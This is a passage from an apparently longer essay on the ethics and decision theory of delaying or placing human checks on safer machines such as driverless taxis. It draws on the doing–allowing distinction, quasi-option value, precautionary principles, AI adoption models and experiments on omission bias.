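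On these criteria, an official who forbids a safer machine counts as doing harm. A company built the machine, so the protection isn't hers to withdraw, even if the machine has yet to start work. Lifting an existing check, however, would count as allowing harm, because the state itself provides that protection for the people the machine would kill, and the protection lasts only while the state enforces it. The doing–allowing distinction would then favour approving the machine, which is the opposite of what the distinction's defenders in this dispute want.

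Other philosophers would judge the official less harshly. Samuel Rickless counts every removal of a barrier as allowing harm, following what most readers take to be Foot's view, and thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of the burning building case. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues offer him some support by suggesting that moral disapproval affects whether people call something doing or allowing. Matthew Hanser puts preventing a rescue in a category of its own. He thinks it is no worse than letting someone die, unless the person preventing the rescue is withholding resources that don't belong to her. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category and place it between doing and allowing. Rickless's view is more favourable to the official than Hanser's, because the machine belongs to someone else.

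In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), McMahan defends the distinction between killing and letting die against the charge that it doesn't match common moral opinion. But he warns against putting too much weight on the intuitions behind it, which he suggests may be less well grounded than one would wish.

In all these cases the means of rescue, such as the firefighter's net, doesn't kill anyone, while the machine in the example kills 60 people a year. If some of them would otherwise have lived, the official who holds the machine back is more like someone who blocks the jeep in Rescue II than like the jumper's enemy. Foot thinks the rescuers may not drive over the man on the road. If she is right, a person who stops them prevents a wrong, even though the five drown. Whether the official has blocked a rescue or prevented a killing therefore depends on whether the company was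 entitled to run the machine.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarianism and Medicine*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan starts from the rule that a doctor may not treat a competent adult against her will, even for her own good. She argues that officials commit a similar wrong when they stop severely ill patients from trying unapproved drugs that might save them. Cato Unbound reports that she would let officials certify drugs and publish the risks, but not forbid people to buy them. Its *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017) quotes her remark that patients may consent to dangerous drugs but "cannot consent to policies that cause them to suffer or die" while they wait.

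Flanigan accuses the official of violating the patient's right to decide about her own body, not of killing her. That would be wrong even if the drug turned out to be useless. The argument covers only risks that people take with their own lives. A patient who wants a machine to treat her without a doctor's approval could use it, and so could a passenger who wants to ride in a driverless taxi. But it wouldn't justify the taxi's risk to pedestrians. On Quinn's account, killing them is so hard to justify because they have a say over their own bodies.

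Many human checks also stop short of a ban. A company that must put a safety monitor in each taxi can still run its taxis, just as a firefighter can still use a net that a colleague has to inspect. The inspector is responsible for the time he takes, which may be a serious matter if people are jumping while he works. But he has only delayed the use of the net, not pulled it away, and he may find a hole that makes it unsafe.

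### Victims nobody can name in advance

An official might instead defend the check by arguing that statistical victims have weaker claims than people she can identify. Sunstein and Vermeule reject this argument. They call paying little attention to statistical deaths a failure of thinking, and say that a government's inability to identify victims beforehand "must be morally irrelevant". The workers who will die building a large highway are real people, although nobody knows their names when the government approves the project.

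The opposing case comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and refuse to add up many small ones to outweigh a large one. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that they should measure complaints about a risky policy beforehand, by the prospects it gives each person.

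Suppose a health service can either treat one patient who will otherwise die or pay for a measure that lowers the risk of death for each of a million people by five in a million. The measure would save five lives on average. On Frick's approach, the patient has by far the strongest complaint, because she would die without treatment, while each of the million would miss out on only a tiny reduction in risk. Someone who gives every life equal weight would pay for the measure. That person can add that if a sealed envelope contained the names of the five who would die without the measure, opening it would give each of them a complaint as strong as the patient's. It seems odd that the right policy should depend on whether anyone opens the envelope. A contractualist can answer that people have to justify their choices to one another with the information they have.

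For most human checks, however, the people on both sides are statistical, because when the official decides, she can't name the people the machine will kill or the people it will save. Investigators will be able to name the machine's victims afterwards, but that has no bearing on a complaint based on people's prospects beforehand. Where someone can be identified in advance, it may be the victim of delay. Abigail Burroughs, the student who died after trying for months to get an unapproved cancer drug, was facing death while officials were deciding, and Frick's reasoning would give her claim more weight than the small risks faced by many future patients.

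His approach can even favour the machine when all the victims are statistical. In a city of a million people who all face the same danger, a machine that cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 60 lowers each person's risk from 100 in a million to 60 in a million. Nobody has a complaint against it beforehand, although some of the 60 might have lived without it. Charlotte Unruh limits the doing–allowing distinction in a similar way. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill had argued that the distinction would paralyse people, because almost anything they do may harm somebody in the distant future. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act raises someone's risk beforehand. If she is right, the lower death toll is enough to justify a machine that makes everybody safer.

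The result changes if the machine makes some people less safe. Suppose 100,000 of the million are children, and the machine raises their yearly deaths from 5 to 20 while cutting deaths among everyone else from 95 to 40. The total still falls from 100 to 60. But each child's risk rises by 150 in a million, while everyone else's falls by only about 61 in a million. On Frick's approach the children have the strongest complaint, so the official should refuse the machine, even though 40 more people a year will die. Someone who counts every death equally would accept it. People with either view could support a human check that applied only where children were at risk, if it removed the extra danger to them without giving up too many of the lives saved elsewhere.

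## The case for extra caution when harm is irreversible or poorly understood

An official who counts every death equally and sees no moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it may still have a reason to delay approving a machine that would probably save lives. She can still approve it after waiting a year, but if she approves it now and it has a serious fault, many people may die before anyone can stop it. According to this defence, she should be more cautious about approving than about waiting, because a mistaken approval may be harder to correct.

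Critics such as Tabarrok, by contrast, think wrongful approval is the easier error to correct. Which side is right about a particular machine depends on how many people would die before somebody noticed the fault and whether a delay would have uncovered it.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in separate work, showed that delay can be valuable even to someone who is not averse to risk. According to the OECD, this requires an uncertain outcome, a decision that is hard to undo, and a chance to learn more before making it. Economists call the value of what a person learns by delaying "quasi-option value".

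Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the result with land that can be developed now or later but never restored. To put numbers on their model, suppose that development would bring a benefit of 10 this year, and that from next year it would be worth either 60 or −50, with equal chances, which averages to 5. A planner who relies on averages expects 15 from developing now and 5 from developing next year, so she develops now. But if she will know by next year which figure is right, she can wait and develop only if it is 60. Waiting is then worth 30 on average, twice as much as developing now.

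Fisher and Hanemann conclude that a planner who ignores the chance to learn will always understate the case for waiting, though she may still be right to go ahead. If the first year's benefit were 30, developing at once would be worth 35 and waiting still only 30. They add that quasi-option value is a result of doing the analysis properly, not a separate benefit to estimate and add in. So an official who has already allowed for what she might learn can't cite irreversibility as a further reason for delay.

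### When a year's delay saves lives

The same reasoning applies to the machine that would cut yearly deaths from 100 to 60. Let *g* be the 40 lives it saves each year if it is sound, and let *p* now stand for the chance that it has a shared fault, meaning a defect present in every copy. The fault would cause *L* deaths before anyone could stop it, and waiting a year would reveal the fault with probability *d*. Assume for simplicity that a faulty machine brings no benefit.

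If the machine is sound, waiting a year costs *g* lives. If it is faulty, waiting saves *L* lives, but only when the wait reveals the fault. Otherwise the official approves the machine a year later and *L* people die anyway. Waiting is therefore better when

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent. If the fault would kill 2,000 people, waiting saves 50 lives on average and loses 38, so the official should wait. If it would kill 200, waiting saves 5 and still loses 38, so she should adopt the machine. Waiting saves as many lives as it loses when *L* is 1,520. The calculation gives no extra weight to deaths that follow from an approval. In the first case, even an official with a *w* of exactly 1, who shows no omission bias, would hold back a machine that she thought had a 95 per cent chance of being sound.

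The calculation also limits how long she should wait. If a year passes and nobody finds a fault, the chance that there is one falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Waiting a second year would save about 26 lives on average but lose 39, so she should now approve the machine. If the fault would kill 20,000 people, four years of waiting would be worthwhile but a fifth would not. Delaying approval indefinitely would need a different justification.

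The size of *L* depends partly on how quickly people can find the fault and switch the machine off. A fault that killed ten people a day would kill 2,000 if stopping it took 200 days, but only 200 if it took 20. Crash reporting and a stop button can therefore justify approving a machine that an official should otherwise hold back. These cheap human checks make early adoption easier to defend, while a check that keeps the machine out of use altogether can be worth the delay only if people learn something in the meantime.

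### Faults that every copy shares

A thousand doctors rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of making one fatal error in a given year, independently of the others. On average ten patients will die each year, and the total will seldom exceed 20. Now suppose all thousand rely on one system with a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that kills one of each doctor's patients. The average is still ten deaths a year, but the deaths come a thousand at a time, on average once every 100 years.

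Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the doctors. But the system's danger is much harder to detect beforehand. Even if the fault is a real possibility, there is a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a death. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, describe a similar hidden danger before the financial crash of 2008. Firms had become more dependent on one another, and calm markets since the 1980s misled people who judged the risk from past data. They also cite the Irish potato famine, because fields planted with a single crop are vulnerable to a single disease.

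Taleb and colleagues add that harm often grows faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten falls from one metre. A thousand casualties in one day could overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with the same number over a year. The shared fault would then also do more harm on average, because more of the injured would die.

One advantage of shared faults is that investigators may learn about every copy of a machine when one fails, whereas a doctor's mistake tells them only about that doctor. The maker can then correct all the copies. The number of people who die before the correction depends on whether the copies fail one after another or all at once.

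### Deaths from delay are irreversible too

Critics can reply that the deaths of the 40 people who die during a year's wait are also irreversible. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, concedes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in one direction. He distinguishes two narrower meanings of the word, one concerning the value of keeping options open and the other concerning losses that are different in kind and perhaps unique. A person's death is a unique loss whether a machine or a delay causes it, so uniqueness favours neither side here. Keeping options open can favour delay, because an official who waits can still approve the machine later but may be unable to undo the harm from approving it now.

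The inequality includes all the harm that delay does to its victims, and the only advantage of waiting under it is the chance to use new information. That advantage disappears if the approval is easy to reverse. New York's test permits last a year, and companies can withdraw their cars from one kind of road, as they did when they suspended driverless service on freeways in 2026. A delay can also be hard to reverse. A company that runs out of money while it waits for approval may no longer exist a year later, and then the official has lost the option of approving its cars.

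### When nobody knows the odds

The official in the example knew that *p* was 5 per cent. In reality she would have to guess, and when *L* is 2,000, her decision changes if *p* is below about 3.8 per cent. Few experts could tell a 3 per cent chance of an unknown fault from a 5 per cent chance.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates problems with a known probability from those where experts can give only a range, such as a risk of catastrophe above 1 per cent and below 10, or not even that. An official deciding whether to wait would reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of that range. At 1 per cent, waiting would save 10 lives on average and lose about 40, while at 10 per cent it would save 100 and lose 36.

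Many people lean towards the pessimistic end in such cases because of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. Most also prefer the first urn when betting on black, so they can't simply believe that the second contains fewer red balls than black. To an official, the present arrangement may look like the first urn because its 100 deaths a year are familiar.

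Philosophers and economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones, is reasonable or a bias. Even if it is reasonable, it supports the present arrangement only where people understand that arrangement better than they understand the machine. In a hospital that has never counted the deaths caused by its doctors' mistakes, the risks of relying on the doctors and on the machine are both unknown.

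A more extreme response is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Over ten years, keeping the present arrangement leads to 1,000 deaths. A sound machine would reduce that to 600, while a faulty one would raise it to 3,000 if it killed 2,000 people before the old arrangement returned. Maximin favours refusal because 1,000 deaths is better than 3,000. It also favours refusal over a century, when refusal leads to 10,000 deaths and adoption to 6,000 or 12,000, and it would do so even if the chance of a fault were one in a billion. Maximin doesn't even support waiting a year before adoption, unless the wait is certain to reveal any fault, because the worst outcome of adoption would otherwise be as bad as before.

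Under another cautious rule, minimax regret, the official compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice she could have made, and picks the one with the smallest gap. The gap is 2,000 deaths if she adopts a faulty machine, and 40 deaths for every year of refusal if she permanently refuses a sound one, which exceeds 2,000 after fifty years. She should therefore refuse the machine if she is planning for the next twenty years, but adopt it if she is planning for the next hundred. Stewart (2021) lists maximin and minimax regret together as conservative rules, but only minimax regret gives the official a reason to consider the invisible graveyard.

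Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* gives a more practical version of the case for caution. He argues that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, he argues, they should also take special precautions against the worst cases. His main example is climate change. Treating precaution as a purchase is useful because regulators can then decide that the price is too high.

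### Precaution that forbids every choice

The precautionary principle has versions that differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. That leaves governments free to compare costs and benefits. Taleb and colleagues propose a much stronger version for extreme dangers, which forbids a suspect action unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

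An official who applied the strong version to everything could not choose anything, because adopting the machine and holding it back might both kill people. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky make a related complaint about a precautionary rule that San Francisco adopted in 2003. As they quote it, the rule doesn't require measures to be cost-effective. They argue that such rules assume what their supporters ought to prove, that a regulation will do more for health than the alternative. Comparing the health benefits with the harms is, they write, "precisely the calculation the precautionary principle says we need not make".

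Stewart reports that Martin Peterson went further in 2006, arguing that several precise formulations of the precautionary principle each conflict with other proposed norms of rational choice, and that the principle is therefore incoherent as a decision rule. This criticism doesn't undermine the value of waiting, which follows from ordinary reasoning about expected deaths rather than from a separate principle of precaution.

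Taleb and colleagues answer the complaint that precaution forbids everything by limiting the precautionary principle to ruin, by which they mean harm that spreads through a whole system and from which it can't recover. A gambler who loses his entire fortune can't place any more bets, however good they would have been. Someone who repeatedly takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined within 10,000 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 50,000. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, because it destroys the whole future. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite result, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

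Taleb and colleagues' argument for extra caution doesn't cover most human checks, because it leaves local harm to ordinary risk management. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, even though an accident could be very serious. A fault in driverless taxis that killed 2,000 passengers and pedestrians would be a disaster, but people could switch off the taxis and go back to driving. By their reasoning, an official should therefore weigh the taxis' costs and benefits. The argument would be relevant to a machine that could cause human extinction.

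Even for such a machine, the reasoning has two weaknesses. First, repeated risks lead to certain ruin only if they don't shrink quickly enough. If people learned enough from each attempt to halve the danger of the next, a risk that began at one in ten thousand would never add up to more than one in five thousand. Second, if ruin counts as infinite harm, refusing a machine also has infinite expected harm whenever the machine might have prevented some other ruin. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are small enough to treat as zero, such as those from the natural variations that life on Earth has survived for three billion years. But then somebody has to judge which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and treating ruin as infinitely harmful was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

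### Learning by trial

Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, makes a different objection, that waiting may teach people very little. He wrote this letter to *American Scientist* just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to defend an earlier article that had called "no risk" the highest risk of all. He says the steam engine would never have survived a rule that forbade trials without a guarantee of safety. First models are seldom reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong.

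Wildavsky's objection amounts to saying that *d* in the inequality is close to zero. If delaying the machine for a year reveals nothing, the delay leads to 38 more deaths on average and prevents none, whatever the value of *L*. A very dangerous fault might then justify refusing the machine permanently, but not delaying it to learn more.

Wildavsky's argument is strongest when errors are small and come one at a time. He accepted that society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he worried about harm that everyone would suffer together. He thought trying to rule out every conceivable risk would make new projects so expensive that only large organisations could afford them. This would concentrate risks and make an unexpected failure more likely to be catastrophic. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. Taleb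 and colleagues also recommend spreading risks across many unrelated sources. Both arguments suggest that a city with driverless taxis from several companies, each running its own software, would be less exposed to a shared fault than a city with one supplier.

### Two models with opposite advice

Economists have built this disagreement about learning into models of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that one will never happen.

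A sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the product of the chance of a disaster that year, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the loss that would follow. This condition has the same form as the inequality for the machine, and neither the planner in the model nor the official is risk-averse. The best course is to let the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow, slowly to begin with and then faster.

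In one numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology can do more damage, and because most of its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay hardly affects them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster progress speeds up adoption.

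Adoption is so slow because the planner learns slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen only from 20 to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years it is still about 3 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the initial 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. The 40-year figure therefore illustrates how the model works but is of little use as a forecast.

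They also assume, for simplicity, that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology, though they mention that early use might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning that happens without use "lab learning" and asks what changes when people discover harms only through use.

Suppose a machine in full use saves 40 lives a year, but there is an even chance that it also kills 100, a net loss of 60. On average the first year loses 10 lives, so a planner who looks only at that year rejects the machine. In Gans's model, a year of full use reveals whether the machine is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it, and if it is safe, it saves another 40 lives in the second year. The second year therefore saves 20 lives on average, and adoption saves an average of 10 over the two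 years. The planner should therefore try the machine even though she expects it to lose lives in the first year, provided that she can withdraw it.

If a planner can't withdraw the machine once it is adopted, the best choice is often to use it in only some places at first. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of places using the machine. With a 42 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt the machine, but one who can learn should begin with about 46 per cent of places and expand to all of them if no harm appears. With a 35 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt it everywhere at once, but one who can learn should start with about 62 per cent. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn is therefore a reason for optimists to adopt more slowly and for moderate pessimists to adopt sooner.

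The two models share most of their reasoning but differ on the factual question of how much people can learn about a machine before they use it. Gans thinks lab learning works well for medicines and buildings, which behave much the same in tests as in use. It works less well for machines whose effects depend on how people respond to them, such as a chatbot in schools or a new way of ranking posts on social media. Driverless cars fall in between. A test track can show whether a car brakes in time, but not what other drivers will do once they learn that it always gives way.

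### Starting small

Fisher and Hanemann wrote in 1985 that if people can learn about an irreversible project only by starting it, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger. How much to do depends on how soon people stop learning from it. An oil company, for example, may need only a few exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Fisher and Hanemann also doubted that starting a project is often the only way to learn about its dangers, since biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down.

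Limited deployment of the machine is the equivalent of drilling an exploratory well. Suppose the official allows 5 per cent of the planned use for a year, which has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a shared fault that would kill 2,000 people in full use. If the fault appears during the trial, it kills 100. Otherwise she extends the machine to everyone, as she would have done after waiting. With *p* at 5 per cent, the average number of lives saved compared with immediate full deployment is as follows.

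| | Waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the fault | Waiting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt everywhere now** | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait a year** | 12 | −38 |
| **Allow 5 per cent of use for a year** | 11 | 11 |

Waiting is slightly better than limited deployment if people can learn just as much without using the machine, because it avoids deaths in a trial. Otherwise, limited deployment is much better than waiting, and also better than immediate adoption. An official who doesn't know how much waiting would reveal therefore has good reason to choose the trial. In 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, called for a pause in training powerful AI systems. Gans recommended small experiments of this kind as an alternative in the magazine Business & Finance.

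Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a different way to start small, a "regulatory sandbox" in which sectors where the technology could do little harm may use it freely, while the most dangerous sectors wait until a fixed date. This limits the damage from a disaster but may teach people little about the dangerous uses. For example, if a machine schedules hospital appointments safely for five years, people still won't know whether it can prescribe drugs safely.

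Human checks can help with a trial too. A doctor who must approve each of a machine's recommendations can record how often she disagrees, and a safety monitor in a taxi can take over before a fault kills anyone. Because the machine is in use during the delay, people learn much more about it than they would under a ban. But when the monitor brakes, nobody can be sure whether the car would have stopped by itself. The company eventually has to run some cars without a monitor to find out.

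Trials have limits wherever they are run. Some faults appear only when a machine is in use everywhere, as when every taxi in a city stops at once and blocks the ambulances. A small trial also can't establish that the machine is safer on average. In a trial covering 5 per cent of use, the present arrangement would lead to about five deaths a year and a sound machine to about three. By chance alone, the sound machine would kill five or more people in nearly one year out of five, and a machine no safer than people would kill three or fewer in about one year out of four. A year's trial could expose a fault that killed 100 people, but it would take a much longer or larger trial to tell whether the machine cuts deaths from 100 to 60 a year.

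## Whether support for human checks comes from bias

Even if both defences of caution are sound, the people who demand human checks might hold their view for a worse reason. The charge of bias is partly a claim about psychology, and psychologists have been testing parts of it since about 1990. In most of their experiments, volunteers imagine choosing between acting and doing nothing, when either could lead to someone's death or injury.

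### A vaccine that kills fewer than the disease

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published the best-known of these experiments in 1990, in a paper later reprinted as *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. Each person gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept and still have their child vaccinated. Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any rate below 10. Baron (1994) reports in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that most people answered well below 9, and that those people's answers averaged about 5. Ritov and Baron found the same reluctance when they asked people to decide as policy makers for large numbers of children.

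Someone who accepts at most 5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from flu counts each vaccine death as two flu deaths, so her *w* is 2. An official with that weight would refuse the machine that cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 60, because the 60 would count as 120. The critics' suspicion is therefore reasonable, at least for officials who resemble the reluctant people in the experiment.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that people were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. Anyone who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing harm would expect this, since such a vaccine kills no one who would otherwise have lived. Baron and Ritov suggest instead that people count vaccine deaths and flu deaths separately, and give a loss in one more weight than an equal gain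 in the other. Both explanations predict this result, so it can't show whether people were following a principle or making a mistake.

People's reluctance is harder to defend in another variation. Ritov and Baron told some people that the vaccine was dangerous only to a particular group of children, but that no test could show who belonged to it. People became even more reluctant to vaccinate, although the overall risk was the same and no parent could have used the extra information.

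Baron also reports that the reluctance largely disappeared once people had considered a version of the Golden Rule. A girl who faces a 10 in 10,000 risk from a disease and a 5 in 10,000 risk from the vaccine would want adults to vaccinate her. People who gave up their judgement so readily probably did not hold it deeply. But the argument works because the same girl faces both risks. It would support a machine that made everybody safer, but would give much weaker support to one that saved adults by putting children in greater danger.

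### A tennis player, a witness and a doctor

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge people who meant to do harm. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent in the final is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing when his opponent orders that dressing. In the other, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, so that the police fine the wrong driver. Most students thought silence less bad (65 per cent in the first story and 68 per cent in the second), and almost nobody thought it worse.

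The proportion was smaller in a second experiment, where the story made John's intentions clearer. John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it himself. Of the 33 people who thought John's intentions were the same in both endings, 10 judged him worse for speaking. The question and some other details had also changed, so the clearer intentions may not be the only cause of the drop.

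The basic result still looks solid. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story and so could not compare speech with silence. They still rated harmful speech worse than harmful silence, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about the speech would give a harsher rating than one who read about the silence roughly 62 per cent of the time. Participants also thought that John and the witness had intended the harm more when they spoke, which may explain part of the gap.

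Unlike John, an official who keeps a human check doesn't want anyone to die, so another of Spranca and colleagues' experiments is closer to her case. Forty-eight people imagined a patient with an infection that had a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but had a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated both options as the doctor, as the patient, and as a public health official deciding for many patients, then did so again with the two percentages swapped.

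On a scale from −100 to 100, inaction scored an average of 16 points higher than treatment across both sets of percentages. The gap was 23 points for the official, though the differences between the three roles could have been due to chance. Most people still preferred the safer option. They favoured doing nothing in only 19 of 144 comparisons (13 per cent) when treatment was safer, and favoured treatment in 2 per cent when doing nothing was safer.

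Most of these participants approved a treatment that cut the risk by a quarter, while the machine cuts deaths by two-fifths. Judging by this experiment, omission bias would make most officials less enthusiastic about the machine but wouldn't lead them to reject it, though many would reject it if they responded like the participants in the vaccine experiment.

### A disputed majority

How researchers ask the question may explain much of the difference. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the usual vaccine experiment, in which people decide whether to vaccinate at each death rate from 0 to 10 in 10,000. An unbiased person would stop vaccinating at 9 or 10, the end of the scale, so anyone who misunderstands the question or answers carelessly can err only in the direction that looks like omission bias.

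Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that faulty measures had wrongly made it seem that most people opposed vaccinating. In their survey of 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally dangerous. People's choices depended mainly on how much regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others not to. Few mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choice.

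Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) with new data that again showed omission bias. They conceded, though, that some people had the opposite bias, towards action, and that the main distinction people drew seemed to be between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly. They argued that omission bias would be worrying even if only a substantial minority had it. That is a fair point about public health, because a minority of unvaccinated children can keep a disease spreading. It helps critics of human checks less, because they want to explain why most of a council voted for safety monitors.

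The best overall estimate comes from *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis that combined 49 results from 21 samples of people. On average, people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). That range runs from an effect that would be hard to notice in everyday life to a large one. Some tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

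An early version of the analysis, a poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman titled *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, put the average at 0.80. It also found that results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and that a few studies showed no effect or the reverse. The average is therefore a poor guide to a case that nobody has studied, such as a vote on driverless taxis.

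Effects in the published analysis were stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This matters because the charge of bias is about decisions. Someone may think worse of a person who kills than of one who lets someone die, yet approve the policy that leads to fewer deaths.

Some evidence links the bias to what people do. *Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating children in schools by default, cites a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to accept a free flu vaccine. But *Nudging Immunity* adds that these tendencies "are not necessarily irrational" and might survive careful reflection.

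### Blame and the official's own interest

Officials might favour inaction because they expect others to blame them for acting. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, propose that people choose omissions partly because others will judge them less harshly for not acting. Parents may reason in the same way. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents with a stronger omission bias were more reluctant to vaccinate, and linked this reluctance to the guilt they expected to feel over any side effects.

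An official who foresees this blame correctly isn't making an error of judgement, though she may be putting her career before other people's lives. Milton Friedman's imaginary drug regulator behaves like this. If real officials do too, teaching them about omission bias would do little good, and critics would do better to change what the public holds officials responsible for.

The public punishes acts more than omissions, even with real money at stake. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had groups of five play a game in which one player could gain 40 units of currency by making another lose 120. Two others could undo the loss by giving up 40 units between them. If they didn't, the fifth player could propose fines for the taker and for the two who had not undone the loss. Players fined the taker more on average, but many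 fined the other two as well, and a substantial proportion thought it equally fair to punish the taker and the other two.

Handfield and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the difference. When someone drops litter on a beach, one person dropped it but everybody nearby could have picked it up, so a rule against littering is easier to enforce than a rule requiring people to clean up. They found only modest evidence that players took this into account. The reason is also weak when a single agency has the power to approve a machine, because it is clear whom to hold accountable for deaths during the delay.

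People can be more willing to act when deciding for others than when deciding for themselves. Scientific American describes a study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10 per cent chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director setting guidelines for many patients were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves.

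### Attachment to the present arrangement

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. In one of their questionnaires, students decided how to invest an inheritance. Some inherited cash, while others learned that much of the money was already in one of the investments they could choose. Students were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already there. They found a similar pattern in Harvard employees' choice of health insurance, where long-standing staff tended to stay in older plans that new staff were less likely to choose. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recognised that some of this could be sensible, because changing takes effort and people know more about what they already have.

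In such cases, keeping the present arrangement also means doing nothing. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated the two by inventing situations in which things would change unless somebody acted. People preferred inaction, even though it brought the change. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias caused at least part of what others had called status quo bias. But later experiments, including some in Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper, found an attachment to the status quo independent of omission bias.

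If Ritov and Baron are right, people will tend to support a human check more when it is already in force than when a council would have to impose it. Omission bias is therefore a poor explanation of the Minneapolis council's vote for safety monitors.

### Whether a victim needs a name

The phrase "invisible graveyard" suggests that people would care more about the victims of delay if they knew who the victims were. Psychologists call the general tendency the identifiable victim effect. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much on average as those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

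The effect has not held up well. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available studies and found a correlation of about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which is close to zero. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, and participants gave no more to Rokia than to the statistical victims.

The case against human checks depends little on the identifiable victim effect. The donors who read statistics still learned that millions of people were hungry. People who hear about a delayed machine seldom see a comparable number, which may be why they overlook the people harmed by the delay. If so, publishing a good estimate would help critics more than publicizing a single victim. The failed replication is mildly encouraging for them, since it suggests that people can respond to numbers about as strongly as to a photograph.

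### Harsher judgement of machines

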